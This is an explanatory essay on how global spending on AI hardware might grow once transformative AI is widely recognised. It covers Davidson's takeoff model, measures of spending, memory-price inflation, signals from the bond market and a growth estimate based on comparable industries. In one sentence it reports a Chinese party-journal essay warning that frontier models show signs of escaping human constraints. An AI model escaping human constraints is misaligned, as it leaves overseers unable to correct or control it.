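# How global spending on computing hardware could grow once transformative AI is widely recognised

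## The question and how hardware spending is measured

Companies and governments buy computing hardware to develop and run AI systems. The amount they buy each year is one of the main inputs to forecasts of AI progress. Some forecasters expect that amount to grow faster once people who control large budgets believe that AI could transform the world economy, and act on that belief. Tom Davidson, who studied the speed of AI progress at the foundation Open Philanthropy, calls this moment "wake-up"; a plainer word is recognition. The question is how fast hardware spending could grow after recognition.

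Transformative AI is AI that changes the world economy about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Davidson's 2023 *Takeoff speeds report* gives the example of a tenfold rise in the rate of economic growth. Gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, has lately grown by about 3% a year, so a tenfold rise would mean growth of about 30% a year.

Compute is the amount of calculation that hardware can perform or has performed. In AI it is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single arithmetic operation on numbers with a movable decimal point. Chipmakers rate their products in FLOP per second, but this rating leaves out much that affects performance. *Transformative AI and Compute* treats memory and the links between chips as parts of performance alongside the arithmetic circuits. *The case for more fine-grained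 tracking of compute for AI* describes systems in which each chip handles only the part of a job that suits it, which gets more work from the same hardware without changing its peak FLOP per second.

More hardware speeds up AI progress partly because developers can train larger models on it. In its summary of Davidson's work, Open Philanthropy writes this as a product:

effective compute in the largest training run = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent on FLOP

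In a training run, a developer fits a model to data. Effective compute is compute adjusted for algorithm quality, so one FLOP with 2025 algorithms might count as ten with 2020 algorithms. If spending doubles while software and chips stay the same, effective compute doubles. The amount of hardware also determines how many copies of a finished model can run at once. Davidson counts a task as ready for automation only when AI can perform it and there is enough compute to replace everyone who does it now.

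A developer can enlarge its training runs by taking a bigger share of the world's existing chips, even if no new ones are made. In Davidson's simplest calculation, which leaves out AI's help with research, effective compute in the largest run grows about fivefold a year while that share is rising and about two and a half times a year afterwards. The share cannot rise for long. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had 10–15% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-equipped developers together probably had under half. Two developers that together started with a fifth of the total and expanded a third faster than the world total would hold about 80% within five years. After that, their growth would depend on how much hardware the whole world makes and installs.

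### Four measures of spending

Figures for "hardware spending" can differ more than twentyfold depending on what they cover, so a growth rate is hard to interpret without knowing which spending it describes. Davidson's background figures, from the early 2020s, are $550 billion a year for all semiconductor sales and about $20 billion for AI chip sales. If AI chip sales had doubled that year and all other sales had stayed the same, total semiconductor sales would have risen by less than 4%.

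| Measure | What it includes | Where it misleads as a measure of AI hardware |
|---|---|---|
| All semiconductor sales | Every kind of chip, including those for phones, cars and household goods | Growth in AI is diluted by everything else; servers, buildings and power equipment are absent |
| AI chip sales | Processors for AI, such as Nvidia's data-centre GPUs | Chips that a company designs for its own use need a separate estimate; most of the surrounding equipment is absent |
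| Large cloud companies' capital expenditure | Their spending on long-lived assets: servers, buildings, power equipment | Includes assets unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses; omits smaller cloud companies and many private owners |
| Total data-centre spending | Equipment, construction and power supply for all owners | Includes ordinary computing unless the analyst separates it out |

These measures overlap, so adding them counts the same hardware several times. In a hypothetical example, a chip designer sells processors for $60,000 to a server builder, which sells the finished server to a cloud company for $75,000. The cloud company spends another $25,000 on the server's share of the building, cooling and power. Its capital expenditure is $100,000, but adding chip sales, server sales and capital expenditure gives $235,000.

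Spending on rented compute also overlaps with capital expenditure. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. OpenAI rents most of its compute, so much of that money pays for the use of machines already counted in its cloud suppliers' capital expenditure. Davidson also gives a figure of about $130 billion a year for semiconductor capital expenditure, but this is what chipmakers spend on factories and production tools. They recover that money through the price of chips, so adding it to chip sales would count it twice.

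Measured spending also depends on when a purchase is counted. For the quarter that ended on 31 July 2026, the server maker Dell reported $16.4 billion in revenue from AI servers, $60.9 billion in AI orders and a backlog of $95 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026). Counting orders instead of revenue would make spending appear 3.7 times as large. Cloud companies can also pay before hardware is delivered, because some suppliers now want payment in advance to guarantee supply.

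Sales of AI chips and servers follow compute most closely. A wider total that includes buildings and power supplies is a better measure of the burden on the world economy, because chips can't run without them. Epoch AI's total for 2026, which covers AI chips and data centres, is close to $1 trillion, or almost 1% of gross world product.

### Continuous and yearly growth rates

Davidson gives growth as continuous rates, while companies and market researchers usually give the change from one year to the next. A continuous rate is the g in e^(gt), where t is time in years, and the equivalent yearly change is e^g − 1. Davidson's central estimate for growth after recognition is 22% continuous, which is about 25% a year and a doubling time of about 3.2 years. To convert the other way, the continuous rate is the natural logarithm of one plus the yearly change. The gap between the two measures widens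 as growth rises, so a modeller's 22% needs to be converted before it is compared with a company's reported growth.

Modellers like continuous growth rates because the rates add when the underlying quantities multiply. The slower pace in Davidson's simple calculation is growth by a factor of two and a half a year, which is a continuous rate of about 92%. His 22% for hardware spending is therefore roughly a quarter of the total, and better chips and software account for the rest.

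### Price and quantity

Spending is the quantity bought multiplied by the average price, so its continuous growth rate is the sum of the growth rates of quantity and price. A buyer who pays more for the same chip gets no extra compute. The price part can be large, as it was for memory chips in 2026.

DRAM is the working memory in servers, personal computers and phones, and demand from AI data centres has outrun its supply. In November 2025 the market research firm TrendForce expected contract prices for conventional DRAM to rise 45–50% in the fourth quarter, according to SemiMedia's *DRAM prices set to climb in Q4 as HBM demand tightens supply* (2025). TrendForce's *1Q26 Memory Price Outlook Sharply Upgraded as QoQ Increases Hit Record Highs* (2026) forecast a further rise of 90–95% in the first quarter of 2026, and its *AI Server Demand Continues to Support Memory Prices in 3Q26* (2026)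 forecast a rise of 13–18% in the third. Together, the low ends of these three forecasts would bring the price to 3.1 times its level in the third quarter of 2025, not counting any rise in the second quarter of 2026.

Quantities moved much less. SK hynix, a South Korean memory maker, expected to ship about 10% more DRAM in the third quarter than in the second, counted in bits, according to S&P Global (2026). Combining that figure with the middle of TrendForce's price range for the same quarter gives:

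- quantity: × 1.10
- price: × 1.155
- spending: × 1.10 × 1.155 = × 1.27

In this example, spending rises 27% in three months while the supply of memory rises 10%. In continuously compounded terms, quantity adds 9.5% and price adds 14.4%, so price accounts for three-fifths of the growth. The example combines SK hynix's volume with a market-wide price. SK hynix also sells high-bandwidth memory, the stacked DRAM that sits beside an AI processor, so its actual revenue may differ from this calculation.

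Micron, the largest American memory maker, had the same experience over a full year. Evertiq's *Memory boom* (2026) gives its quarterly revenue as $54.2 billion, almost five times the level a year earlier, with a gross margin (the share of revenue left after the cost of making the goods) of 87%. In the Micron unit that sells memory for phones and personal computers, the operating margin, which also subtracts other running costs, rose from 29% to 88%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Micron now has an 88% margin on consumer memory*. Costs fell from 71 cents per dollar of revenue to 12 cents. If the cost per bit stayed the same, the price per bit rose to roughly 5.9 times its earlier level (0.71 ÷ 0.12). The unit also shipped less memory in the latest quarter, the only Micron unit to do so.

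Some buyers faced larger price increases than others. The operating margin of Micron's cloud memory unit rose from 48% to 76%, which on the same assumption means a price about 2.2 times as high. Contracts may explain part of the difference, though the two units also sell different products. TrendForce's *Long-Term Agreements Cap Price Increases* (2026) notes that several American cloud companies had signed multi-year agreements that limit how much suppliers can raise prices. Applying the market price of memory to the largest AI buyers would probably overstate the inflation they face.

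By July, makers of phones and personal computers were close to the most they could afford to pay for memory, so TrendForce expected price rises to slow. But the shortage had not ended, and Micron expects supply to tighten further in 2027 and 2028. Micron had already warned in March, in its *Fiscal Q2 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2026), that a lack of memory was holding back both AI servers and ordinary ones, and it expected the number of servers sold to grow by only a low-teens percentage in 2026. A shortage of one part can thus limit the number of complete machines while raising the cost of each.

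Prices of whole servers are harder to interpret because the product changes. The research firm IDC found that second-quarter server revenue rose 52% from a year earlier while unit sales rose 15.4%, so the average server cost about 32% more. Some of that increase reflects scarcity, and some reflects better machines, since newer processors can do more calculation. A careful account separates the number of machines, the compute in each machine, and the price of a machine of fixed quality. Only a rise in that price is inflation in the ordinary sense.

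Dell's revenue from AI servers doubled over the year mainly because it sold more of them, and partly because average prices rose. Memory is the extreme case of price-driven growth in 2026, so its price rise is a poor measure of inflation across all AI hardware.

### What Davidson's "$ on FLOP" counts

Davidson's 22% growth rate applies to something like the number of chips in the world, although he calls this quantity "$ on FLOP globally", which sounds like a sum of money. He explains this in the *Takeoff speeds report*, where he also reads "FLOP per dollar" as FLOP per chip. The 22% leaves out how much stronger demand would raise the price of a chip of fixed quality.

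He does so because he expects that, once transformative AI is widely recognised, buyers would be willing to pay for more chips than manufacturers could design and make, and some of the extra money would only raise prices. The number of chips would then be a better guide to AI progress than the amount spent. The shortages of 2026 lend this some support. Epoch AI reported in May that the hourly price of renting AI processors had risen about 30% during the year.

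Spending in the everyday sense would therefore grow faster than 22% if chips became more expensive. If the price of a chip of fixed quality rose at a continuous rate of 10% a year, spending would grow at a continuous rate of 32%, or about 38% a year, while the number of chips still grew at 22%. A 70% rise in AI capital expenditure in one year does not by itself refute Davidson's estimate, because part of the rise may come from higher prices and part from a shift of production from other chips to AI chips.

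Computing power can also grow faster than spending. Epoch AI counts AI chips in H100-equivalents, which weight each chip by its computing power relative to the H100, an Nvidia processor from 2022. Measured this way, the world's stock of AI chips roughly tripled in 2025, while the capital expenditure of the largest cloud companies rose by about 70%. Better chips account for part of the gap. The rest arises because capital expenditure measures a year's purchases rather than a stock, and a young stock can triple without yearly purchases tripling.

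Davidson's simplification leaves a mismatch of units in his model. The growth rate is for the number of chips, but the ceiling on growth is a share of gross world product, which is measured in money. If scarcity doubled the price of chips, buyers would reach the ceiling with half as many of them.

### Yearly production and the installed stock

Developers train and run AI on the whole stock of chips in operation, including those made in earlier years. If production has grown at a steady rate for a long time, the stock grows at the same rate, so Davidson's main estimate uses one as a stand-in for the other. When production growth speeds up, the stock's growth takes time to catch up. Davidson's simulation of AI progress, the Full Takeoff Model, includes this delay, which he finds makes the transition to advanced AI slightly slower.

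To see where the delay comes from, suppose the world produces 100 chips a year and has a stock of 200, in line with Davidson's assumption that the stock is twice a year's output. The stock's growth rate is yearly output divided by the stock, minus the share of the stock that owners retire each year. New chips add 50% a year, so for the stock to grow at only 5%, in step with output, owners must retire 45% of it each year.

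If the growth rate of output jumps from 5% to 22%, both continuously compounded, and the retirement rate stays the same, the stock still grows at 5% on the day of the jump, because factories are still making chips at a rate of 100 a year. The stock's growth speeds up only as the additional output accumulates.

| Years after the jump | Output per year | Installed stock | Growth rate of stock | Stock if it had grown at 22% from the start |
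|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 200 | 5% | 200 |
| 1 | 125 | 218 | 12% | 249 |
| 2 | 155 | 252 | 17% | 311 |
| 3 | 193 | 302 | 19% | 387 |
| 5 | 300 | 454 | 21% | 601 |

After five years the world has 454 chips, whereas applying 22% growth directly to the stock would give 601. The stock remains about a quarter below that projection from then on, and reaches any given size about 16 months later. The ratio of the stock to yearly output falls from 2 and settles at about 1.5.

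Retirement at 45% a year is fast, and slower retirement makes the delay longer. If 10% of the stock were retired each year, a stock growing at 5% would begin at 6.7 times yearly output, and the eventual delay would be about 3.4 years. Cumulative research spending is the extreme case, since nothing leaves the total. In the summary of Davidson's work on the website of Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), growth in yearly spending on hardware research jumps from 5% to 17%, and growth in the cumulative total takes about eight years to pass 10%.

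The stock of AI chips at the end of 2025 was much younger than a steady 5% would produce. Epoch AI estimates that total sales had reached about 20 million H100-equivalents, roughly triple the figure a year before, so about two-thirds of that computing power was less than a year old. The stock was about one and a half times the year's sales, which is near Davidson's ratio, but here rapid growth in sales explains the ratio without rapid retirement. Even if yearly spending stopped rising, a stock this young would keep growing for some time, because each year's purchases would still be large relative to the existing stock.

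Chips also take time to come into use after they are sold. About 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents were in operation at the end of 2025 if the delay was one quarter, or about 12 million if it was two. CoreWeave, an AI cloud company, said in May 2025 that it took about three months after delivery to start earning money from its hardware, and it had cut this to weeks by the end of the year. But sellers such as Nvidia may record revenue before the cloud company receives the hardware, so the delay between reported sales and usable compute can be longer than the installation time.

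## Deciding when recognition has happened

A forecast in which hardware spending speeds up once transformative AI is widely recognised needs a date for that recognition, or at least a way to tell whether it has already happened. Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* ties it to recognition by key actors, meaning governments of powerful nations, leaders of large technology companies, and militaries. The list does not include the general public or AI researchers.

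Davidson's test for recognition is whether people act on the belief that AI is important, not just whether they hold it. In 2023, he thought governments, chipmakers and investors already knew AI was important but were acting as if its potential were far smaller than it is. Yearly investment in AI was then in the tens of billions of dollars, while he expected that systems short of full human ability could add tens of trillions a year to world output.

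If an analyst dates recognition by looking for a jump in spending, the claim that recognition makes spending jump is true by definition, and no evidence could count against it. A useful test needs some sign of belief other than spending.

Davidson describes two ways recognition could happen. Impressive demonstrations might persuade outsiders to invest before AI earns much, or AI companies might earn large revenues and reinvest them. He expects demonstrations to be enough, and thinks recognition will come at the latest when AI is producing tens of trillions of dollars a year. The route affects the timing, since a demonstration can reach every finance minister within a week, while revenue takes years to build up. Davidson explains in his summary for Open Philanthropy that he models neither route in detail and only estimates how fast investment grows overall.

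### The 6% trigger

A simulation needs a definite threshold for recognition. In the Full Takeoff Model, recognition happens when AI can readily automate 6% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020. A cognitive task is any part of a job that people do with their brains or could do remotely. Its weight is its share of what people earned from such tasks in 2020. If writing reports took up a tenth of accountants' paid time, it counts for a tenth of accountants' pay. Fixing the weights at 2020 keeps the measure from shrinking as AI advances. Automation lowers a task's price, so at current prices a fully automated task might soon count for very little.

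"Readily" means that organisations would find it profitable to do the engineering and rearrange their work, and could finish within a year if they made it a priority. The trigger therefore depends on what AI could do, whether or not anyone has put it to use.

Automating 6% of tasks would be worth roughly $3 trillion a year, based on the figures in Davidson's summary of about $100 trillion for annual world output and about half for workers' share. His full report uses a cruder method for 20% automation, which assumes that the freed workers all move to the remaining tasks. Applied to 6%, that method gives a 6.4% gain in output, or $5.4 trillion on his older figure of $85 trillion for world output. When he wrote, estimates of the AI market ranged from $10 billion to $100 billion, and he inferred that AI could readily automate less than 1% of tasks.

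Davidson's best guess is that recognition will come when AI can automate 6% of tasks. He is more confident that it will come before 20%, since few governments or companies could overlook an opportunity worth $10 trillion a year. He concedes that the percentage would be hard to measure. Revenue is a poor substitute, because customers may take years to adopt a tool that already works, and competition between AI companies may leave most of the benefit with customers.

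### One switch or several

When AI reaches the trigger, several growth rates in the model change at once. Growth in hardware research jumps to 17%, and growth in the labour devoted to software research rises from 20% to 25%, both as continuous rates. Davidson calls these "hacky assumptions" that stand in for a model of investors' and companies' incentives.

Organisations would respond to transformative AI at different times. A chief executive can change a budget within a quarter, while a legislature may need years. Suppose that technology companies initially account for 50% of hardware spending, other investors for 30% and governments for 20%. Each group's spending grows 10% a year before it recognises transformative AI and 30% a year afterwards. The companies recognise it at the start, the investors after two years and the governments after four. Total spending then grows by 20%, 21%, 27%,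 27% and 30% in successive years. After five years it is about three times its starting level, compared with 3.7 times if all three groups had recognised transformative AI at the start.

Analysts would underestimate later growth if they treated the first year's 20% as the full effect of recognition, and would miss four years of faster growth if they waited until governments were convinced.

There is still a case for treating recognition as a single switch. If factory capacity rather than demand sets the limit after recognition, as Davidson expects, it is enough to convince the buyers needed to take everything the factories can make. A government convinced after that would mostly raise prices and take chips from other buyers. The memory shortage of 2026 suggests that, for some parts, technology companies can create enough demand almost alone. But chipmakers have to be convinced too, because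 a manufacturer with a full order book may still decline to build a factory if it doubts that the orders will last.

### Public attention, investors and governments

Since 2022, public attention, company budgets, share prices and official opinion have moved at different times. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, date a substantial rise in public attention to the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Large companies' spending did not follow for at least a year. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, compiled capital expenditure from the filings of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. The total was about $150 billion in both 2022 and 2023, then rose 51% in 2024. Amazon's spending cut in 2023 offset growth at the other four companies, but their combined spending rose only about 7% that year. Some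 of the delay must be the time it takes to order equipment and build facilities.

Forecasters on Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, changed their minds more steadily. Their median date for artificial general intelligence moved from about 2060 to about 2028 over the four years to March 2026, though few of them control a large budget.

Share prices can react to a story without any new evidence about AI. In February 2026 the research firm Citrini published a fictional memo dated June 2028, in which companies replace office workers with AI, the workers stop spending, and the companies respond by automating more. Share prices fell at about the same time, and some commentators blamed the memo, though the timing alone can't establish that it caused the fall. In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), the economist Basil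 Halperin took the episode as a sign of how far ahead shareholders look, but he wasn't convinced by the memo's economics, since someone has to receive the income from what the economy produces.

Public attention to AI risk surged in September 2026 after Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from the AI developer Anthropic and warned that AI could cause human extinction, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter that month. People who take such a warning seriously believe that AI could transform the world, but they are unlikely to want more data centres. This kind of belief could slow spending on hardware if voters press governments to restrict it.

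Officials can hold the same mixture of views. In November 2026 Qiushi, the theory journal of the Chinese Communist Party, published an essay warning that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, according to *Trump on superintelligence*, a LessWrong post from that month. The essay is good evidence that the idea has reached people close to China's leadership, but weak evidence about hardware budgets, because a government with this fear might spend more to stay ahead or might try to slow everyone down.

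American central bankers have so far treated AI as a boost to productivity. *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?* (Christensen and Rudebusch, 2026) quotes Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, who "modestly" raised his estimate of the long-run real interest rate because of higher productivity. Kevin Warsh, the Fed's chair, expects AI to hold inflation down. Neither view requires growth on the scale of a new industrial revolution.

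### A forecast of recognition by the end of 2026

A 2025 update of the Full Takeoff Model named 2026 as the year when most of society would "wake up" to the prospect of AI that can do almost all human work. It called the period from then until full automation of the economy "crunch time".

Its reasoning starts from the growth in effective compute. Developers were using four to five times as much compute each year and algorithms were becoming about three times as efficient, so effective compute was growing about twelvefold a year, compared with about two and a half times in the original model. The author then estimated that the best models of late 2024 could automate 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. Davidson had assumed that going from 1% to 100% of tasks takes about a millionfold increase in effective compute. From the new starting point, full automation would need about 2 × 10³² effective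 FLOP instead of 10³⁶. In the central scenario, AI can automate 10% of AI research tasks by the end of 2025, 20% by the end of 2026, and the whole economy by the end of 2028. The author expected 2026 to bring a surge of investment in chips, energy and AI companies, along with more public concern and regulation.

The 2.5% estimate is the weakest step, and the author admits it is hard to ground in data. It rests partly on tests by the evaluator METR, in which late-2024 models scored about as well as human researchers given four hours for the same task. The percentages also refer to AI research, whereas Davidson's 6% refers to the whole economy. Research is probably easier to automate than the economy as a whole, so AI could automate 20% of research tasks while automating a much smaller share of all work.

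Investment and public concern did surge in 2026, but it is more doubtful that "most of society" had recognised AI's potential. The bond market is one place to look for evidence of that recognition.

### What long-term interest rates could reveal

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that if investors expected transformative AI soon, real interest rates (interest rates minus expected inflation) would be much higher. People who expect to be far richer in twenty years have little reason to save now. People who expect to be dead have little reason either. In both cases savings become scarce and borrowers have to pay more for them. The simplest version of the theory is:

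real interest rate ≈ impatience + yearly risk of extinction + θ × expected growth of consumption

Here θ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to people as they become richer. If θ is 1, a rise in expected growth from 2% to 30% a year adds 28 percentage points to the real interest rate. Share prices are harder to interpret because fast growth raises future profits but also makes investors discount them more heavily, and extinction would make shares worthless.

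Using inflation-linked bonds from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, Chow and colleagues found that higher real interest rates over 10, 15 and 20 years went with higher economic growth over the same periods. They found similar results for 89 countries using surveys of expected inflation. None of these countries has ever grown at 30% a year, so the evidence covers a much narrower range of growth rates than the one that matters here.

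In an earlier essay, from January 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish noted that 30- to 50-year real rates were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or investors were badly underestimating it. Either way, bond investors had not yet recognised AI's potential, so dating recognition doesn't require deciding which is right.

Rates have risen since. On 31 March 2026 Halperin put the US 30-year real rate at 2.75%, the highest in 20 to 25 years but still within the normal historical range. He thinks this level rules out a strong market expectation of 30% growth soon, but that an expectation of 5% growth would be hard to detect.

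If investors gave transformative AI a low but serious probability, that would also be hard to detect from interest rates. Suppose they come to think there is a 10% chance that extinction or unlimited abundance will make money useless to them within 30 years. The price of a bond that makes a single payment in 30 years then falls by 10%, which raises its yearly yield by only about 0.35 percentage points. At a 50% chance, the yield rises by about 2.3 points. A 2.75% rate is therefore strong evidence that investors aren't nearly certain of such an outcome, but rather weak evidence that they give it less than a 10% chance, even though a 10% chance might already justify a great deal of spending on chips.

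### Bond yields around AI releases

Interest rates depend on many things besides AI, so several economists have looked at how yields change around AI news. In the July 2026 version of their paper, Andrews and Farboodi study 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Long-term yields on US government bonds fell around these dates, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which the Metaculus forecast date for general AI moved earlier.

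This is the opposite of what the simple theory predicts for good news about AI. In a standard model with θ equal to 2, the average release would mean investors lowered their forecast of yearly consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points, or their estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome (extinction or unlimited abundance) by 0.098 points. It seems odd that progress in AI would lead investors to do either.

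Christensen and Rudebusch find a change in the same direction using a different measure, their estimate of the natural rate of interest, which is the short-term real rate that would prevail once temporary disturbances had passed. The natural rate has risen by about one percentage point since 2020, and many economists have attributed the rise to AI. But it fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points in the three-day windows around AI releases, so the releases don't explain the rise. Investors may also learn about AI at other times, for example from company earnings or from using the models at work, and a study of release dates would miss that.

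One explanation for the falling yields is that the gains from AI may go to shareholders rather than to the households whose saving sets the price of safe bonds. In a model by Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, those households expect to do worse and want to save more. The safe interest rate falls to near zero even though growth rises from 2% to 11% a year, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). If Maresca is right, low rates don't rule out widespread belief in transformative AI.

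Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) reports that yields fell around releases of closed models, as Andrews and Farboodi had found, but rose around releases of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. One possible explanation is that closed models leave more of the gains with a few owners, but open and closed models also differ in who makes them and how capable they are.

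Another explanation is that faster growth brings in more tax, which makes US government bonds safer and so lowers the interest that investors demand. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* estimates that an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth would raise the fundamental value of the debt by $1.3 trillion. If investors fully took this into account, yields would fall by about 0.7 percentage points. An effect that large could easily hide the rise in yields that Chow and colleagues predict from modest growth, but is unlikely to hide the rise from 30% growth.

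Andrews and Farboodi conclude that investors take the possibility of transformative AI seriously, because AI releases move the prices of assets that have no direct connection to AI. This seems right, but nobody can yet turn the size of the bond market's reaction to AI into a probability of transformative AI.

### Working backwards from investment

Wachter and Wachter infer what managers must believe from what their companies spend. They assume that the five large technology companies invest only as much as they can expect to earn back, and calculate how much more productive AI capital would have to be to justify the investment.

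Before the boom, the five companies invested $155 billion a year. If a quarter of AI capital wears out each year and this investment just replaced it, the companies had $620 billion of capital. Wachter and Wachter put investment over 2024–2027 at $2,452 billion. In their model the best amount of capital rises in proportion to productivity, so if productivity is multiplied by m, the companies expand their capital to m times its old level in the first year and then replace a quarter of it in each of the next three. This gives:

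2,452 = 620 × (1.75m − 0.75), so m ≈ 2.7

The model then allows for two more jumps of the same size, one in 2029 and one in 2030, each with a 50% probability. Extra growth in US output by 2030 totals 5 percentage points if neither happens and 58 points if both do. Because the outcomes are so uncertain, people in the model also save as a precaution. The safe interest rate rises by only about half a point, while the extra return that investors require on shares rises by about three points. Interest rates can therefore stay fairly ordinary even when people have high hopes for AI.

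The main objection, which Wachter and Wachter raise themselves, is that managers may be wrong, as they were in the late 1990s when telecommunications companies laid far too much fibre-optic cable. Managers may also knowingly overspend in a race where each hopes to take most of the market. A bubble would not make recognition much harder to date, because managers who are mistaken about AI still believe in it. A race is a bigger problem, because a company might build data centres mainly out of fear that its rivals will.

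The numbers are also less certain than they look. The 2027 figure of $1,090 billion is 44% of the four-year total, and none of the five companies had issued formal guidance for that year. Stopping the calculation at 2026 lowers the productivity factor from 2.7 to about 2.0. The 50% probabilities represent maximum uncertainty and do not come from data, so the upper end of the growth range is more an illustration than an estimate. Part of the spending also reflects higher prices for memory and other components, which the calculation treats as real investment.

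The method also can't provide independent evidence that belief causes spending, because it infers belief from spending. Davidson's definition can lead to the same circularity.

### Signs of partial and full recognition

By late 2026, the leaders of large technology companies had gone furthest toward recognising transformative AI. One sign is the length of their commitments. Microsoft's signed leases that had not yet begun grew from $92.7 billion in June 2025 to $196.6 billion in March 2026, according to Wachter and Wachter, with start dates as late as the 2031 fiscal year. A company that expected a short boom would avoid such obligations. Another sign would be spending that kept growing through a bad year for AI revenue or share prices, since companies that were only reinvesting their earnings would have to cut back.

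Chipmakers would show full recognition by building factories well ahead of firm orders. As long as they ask customers to pay in advance, they are shifting part of the risk to those customers, which suggests they are still unsure how long demand will last.

Spending is the main sign of recognition by governments and militaries. Full recognition would mean appropriations for AI hardware on the scale of a major weapons programme, or orders that give data centres first claim on power and equipment. Speeches and essays about superintelligence are weaker evidence, as are safety laws, because they require much less money.

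A sharp rise in long-term real interest rates after AI news would be strong evidence that investors in general had come to expect transformative AI, especially if rates rose in several countries at once, including ones with little public debt. Continued low rates would be much weaker evidence that they had not, because economists have found many ways AI could push rates down.

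## Estimating the growth rate from comparable industries

Davidson bases his 22% growth rate for the period after recognition on industries that expanded quickly when demand for their products was strong. In the *Takeoff speeds report* he describes this and his other investment figures as "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data".

He assumes that production, not willingness to pay, would limit growth. His example is a buyer who wanted $100 billion of AI chips when he was writing. Nvidia had a large part of the market and sold about $10 billion of data-centre products in 2022, so nobody could have filled the order, and the buyer would have had to accept chips much less suited to AI. Offering more money would help somewhat by drawing skilled people from other well-paid work, but new workers need training and a limited number of people can train them.

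The example shows that supply can't respond to a huge order within a year. It is weaker evidence about how supply would respond over a decade, when chipmakers have time to build as many factories as they expect to have orders for. Davidson is therefore estimating how fast production could grow if the world were expanding it roughly as fast as possible.

### Four comparisons

Davidson collected growth rates for four comparisons and judged what each implies for chip production once transformative AI is widely recognised. The rates below are continuous except those in the third column.

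| Comparison | Growth rate | Equivalent yearly change | Davidson's range for chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semiconductor revenue | 6% (2012–20), 18% (2018–20) | 6%, 20% | 5–20% |
| TSMC revenue | 14% (2011–21), 29% (2019–21) | 15%, 34% | 15–30% |
| Munitions output in the Second World War | 20–45% | 22–57% | 20–30% |
| Time to build a chip factory (5 years, 2 years) | 14%, 35% | 15%, 42% | 10–25% |

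He gives semiconductor revenue the least weight because ordinary demand limited its growth, and demand after recognition would be much higher. The 18% might be closer to the industry's maximum growth rate, but it might also reflect a temporary jump in demand that supply didn't match.

TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes chips to other companies' designs, is a better guide in one respect. Total demand limits it less, because a single company can grow faster than its market by taking customers from rivals. Its capital expenditure was growing at 35%, which Davidson takes as a sign that it was adding real capacity and not just raising prices. But its workforce grew at only 8%, and he doubts that output could grow at 30% for long without faster hiring. TSMC can also recruit from its rivals, which the world's chipmakers as a whole can't do. But buyers would be willing to pay much more after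 recognition than in 2021.

For munitions, growth rates in most of the countries he looked at fall between 20% and 45%, with the United States as high as 80% from a low base. He lowers the top of the range to 30% for chips because their supply chain is far more complicated. Wartime governments also converted existing factories to make munitions, but few factories could be converted to make cutting-edge chips.

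The last comparison is a small calculation. If the number of chip factories, or fabs, doubles in the time it takes to build one, then:

growth rate = ln 2 ÷ construction time

Estimates of construction time run from two to five years, which gives growth rates of 35% and 14%. Davidson considers the doubling assumption aggressive, so he lowers the range to 10–25%.

He then leaves out semiconductor revenue and averages the midpoints of the other three ranges:

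(22.5% + 25% + 17.5%) ÷ 3 ≈ 22%

He also considered the market for AI chips, which was growing at about 30%, but didn't use that rate. The growth probably came from making AI chips in place of other chips, and it would have to slow once AI chips made up most of the total.

Davidson would be surprised by a rate below 10% or above 40%. Anything under 10% falls outside all three ranges he averaged and seems to him very low for a world trying its best to make more chips. Growth above 40% would double production in under 21 months, which seems very fast for a complex process that depends on specialised workers. Even within this range, production after ten years could vary widely, growing 2.7-fold at 10%, ninefold at 22% and 55-fold at 40%.

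### Testing the estimate

The equal weighting matters very little. Any weighting of Davidson's three ranges would give an estimate between 17.5% and 25%, and adding semiconductor revenue as a fourth equal part would lower the equally weighted estimate only to 19%.

His adjustments to the ranges matter more. The midpoints of the original figures for TSMC, munitions and fabs average 26%, which over ten years gives about 50% more production than 22%. Most of the reduction comes from his view that chips are harder to make than munitions. That seems right, but no measurement supports choosing 30% as the upper end instead of, say, 20% or 35%.

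Averaging these numbers is also odd, because they measure different things. TSMC's growth is what one company achieved in a market, the munitions figures show what governments achieved in a total war, and the fab calculation is meant as a limit on how fast an industry can copy itself. If building fabs is the slowest step, a high figure for munitions is no reason to expect chip production to grow faster. The answer would then be closer to 17.5%, at which production doubles in four years instead of a little over three.

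In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, an external reviewer objects to a similar step elsewhere in Davidson's work. The reviewer argues that several of Davidson's estimates of how much more compute full automation needs are lower bounds, so Davidson should use the largest instead of an average. By the same reasoning, an estimate based on several upper limits on production should use the lowest, provided each limit is real.

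Another difficulty is that Davidson wants the growth in the number of chips, but TSMC's revenue also depends on their price. Newer chips tend to sell for more because they do more, and he counts that improvement separately as hardware progress, so his forecast counts some of it twice. Davidson acknowledges this and expects that correcting it would slightly lower his estimate for the number of chips and raise his estimate for progress from research, with a fairly small net effect. The growth in TSMC's capital expenditure doesn't show how much of the revenue growth came from selling more chips, since a company can add factories and raise prices in the same year.

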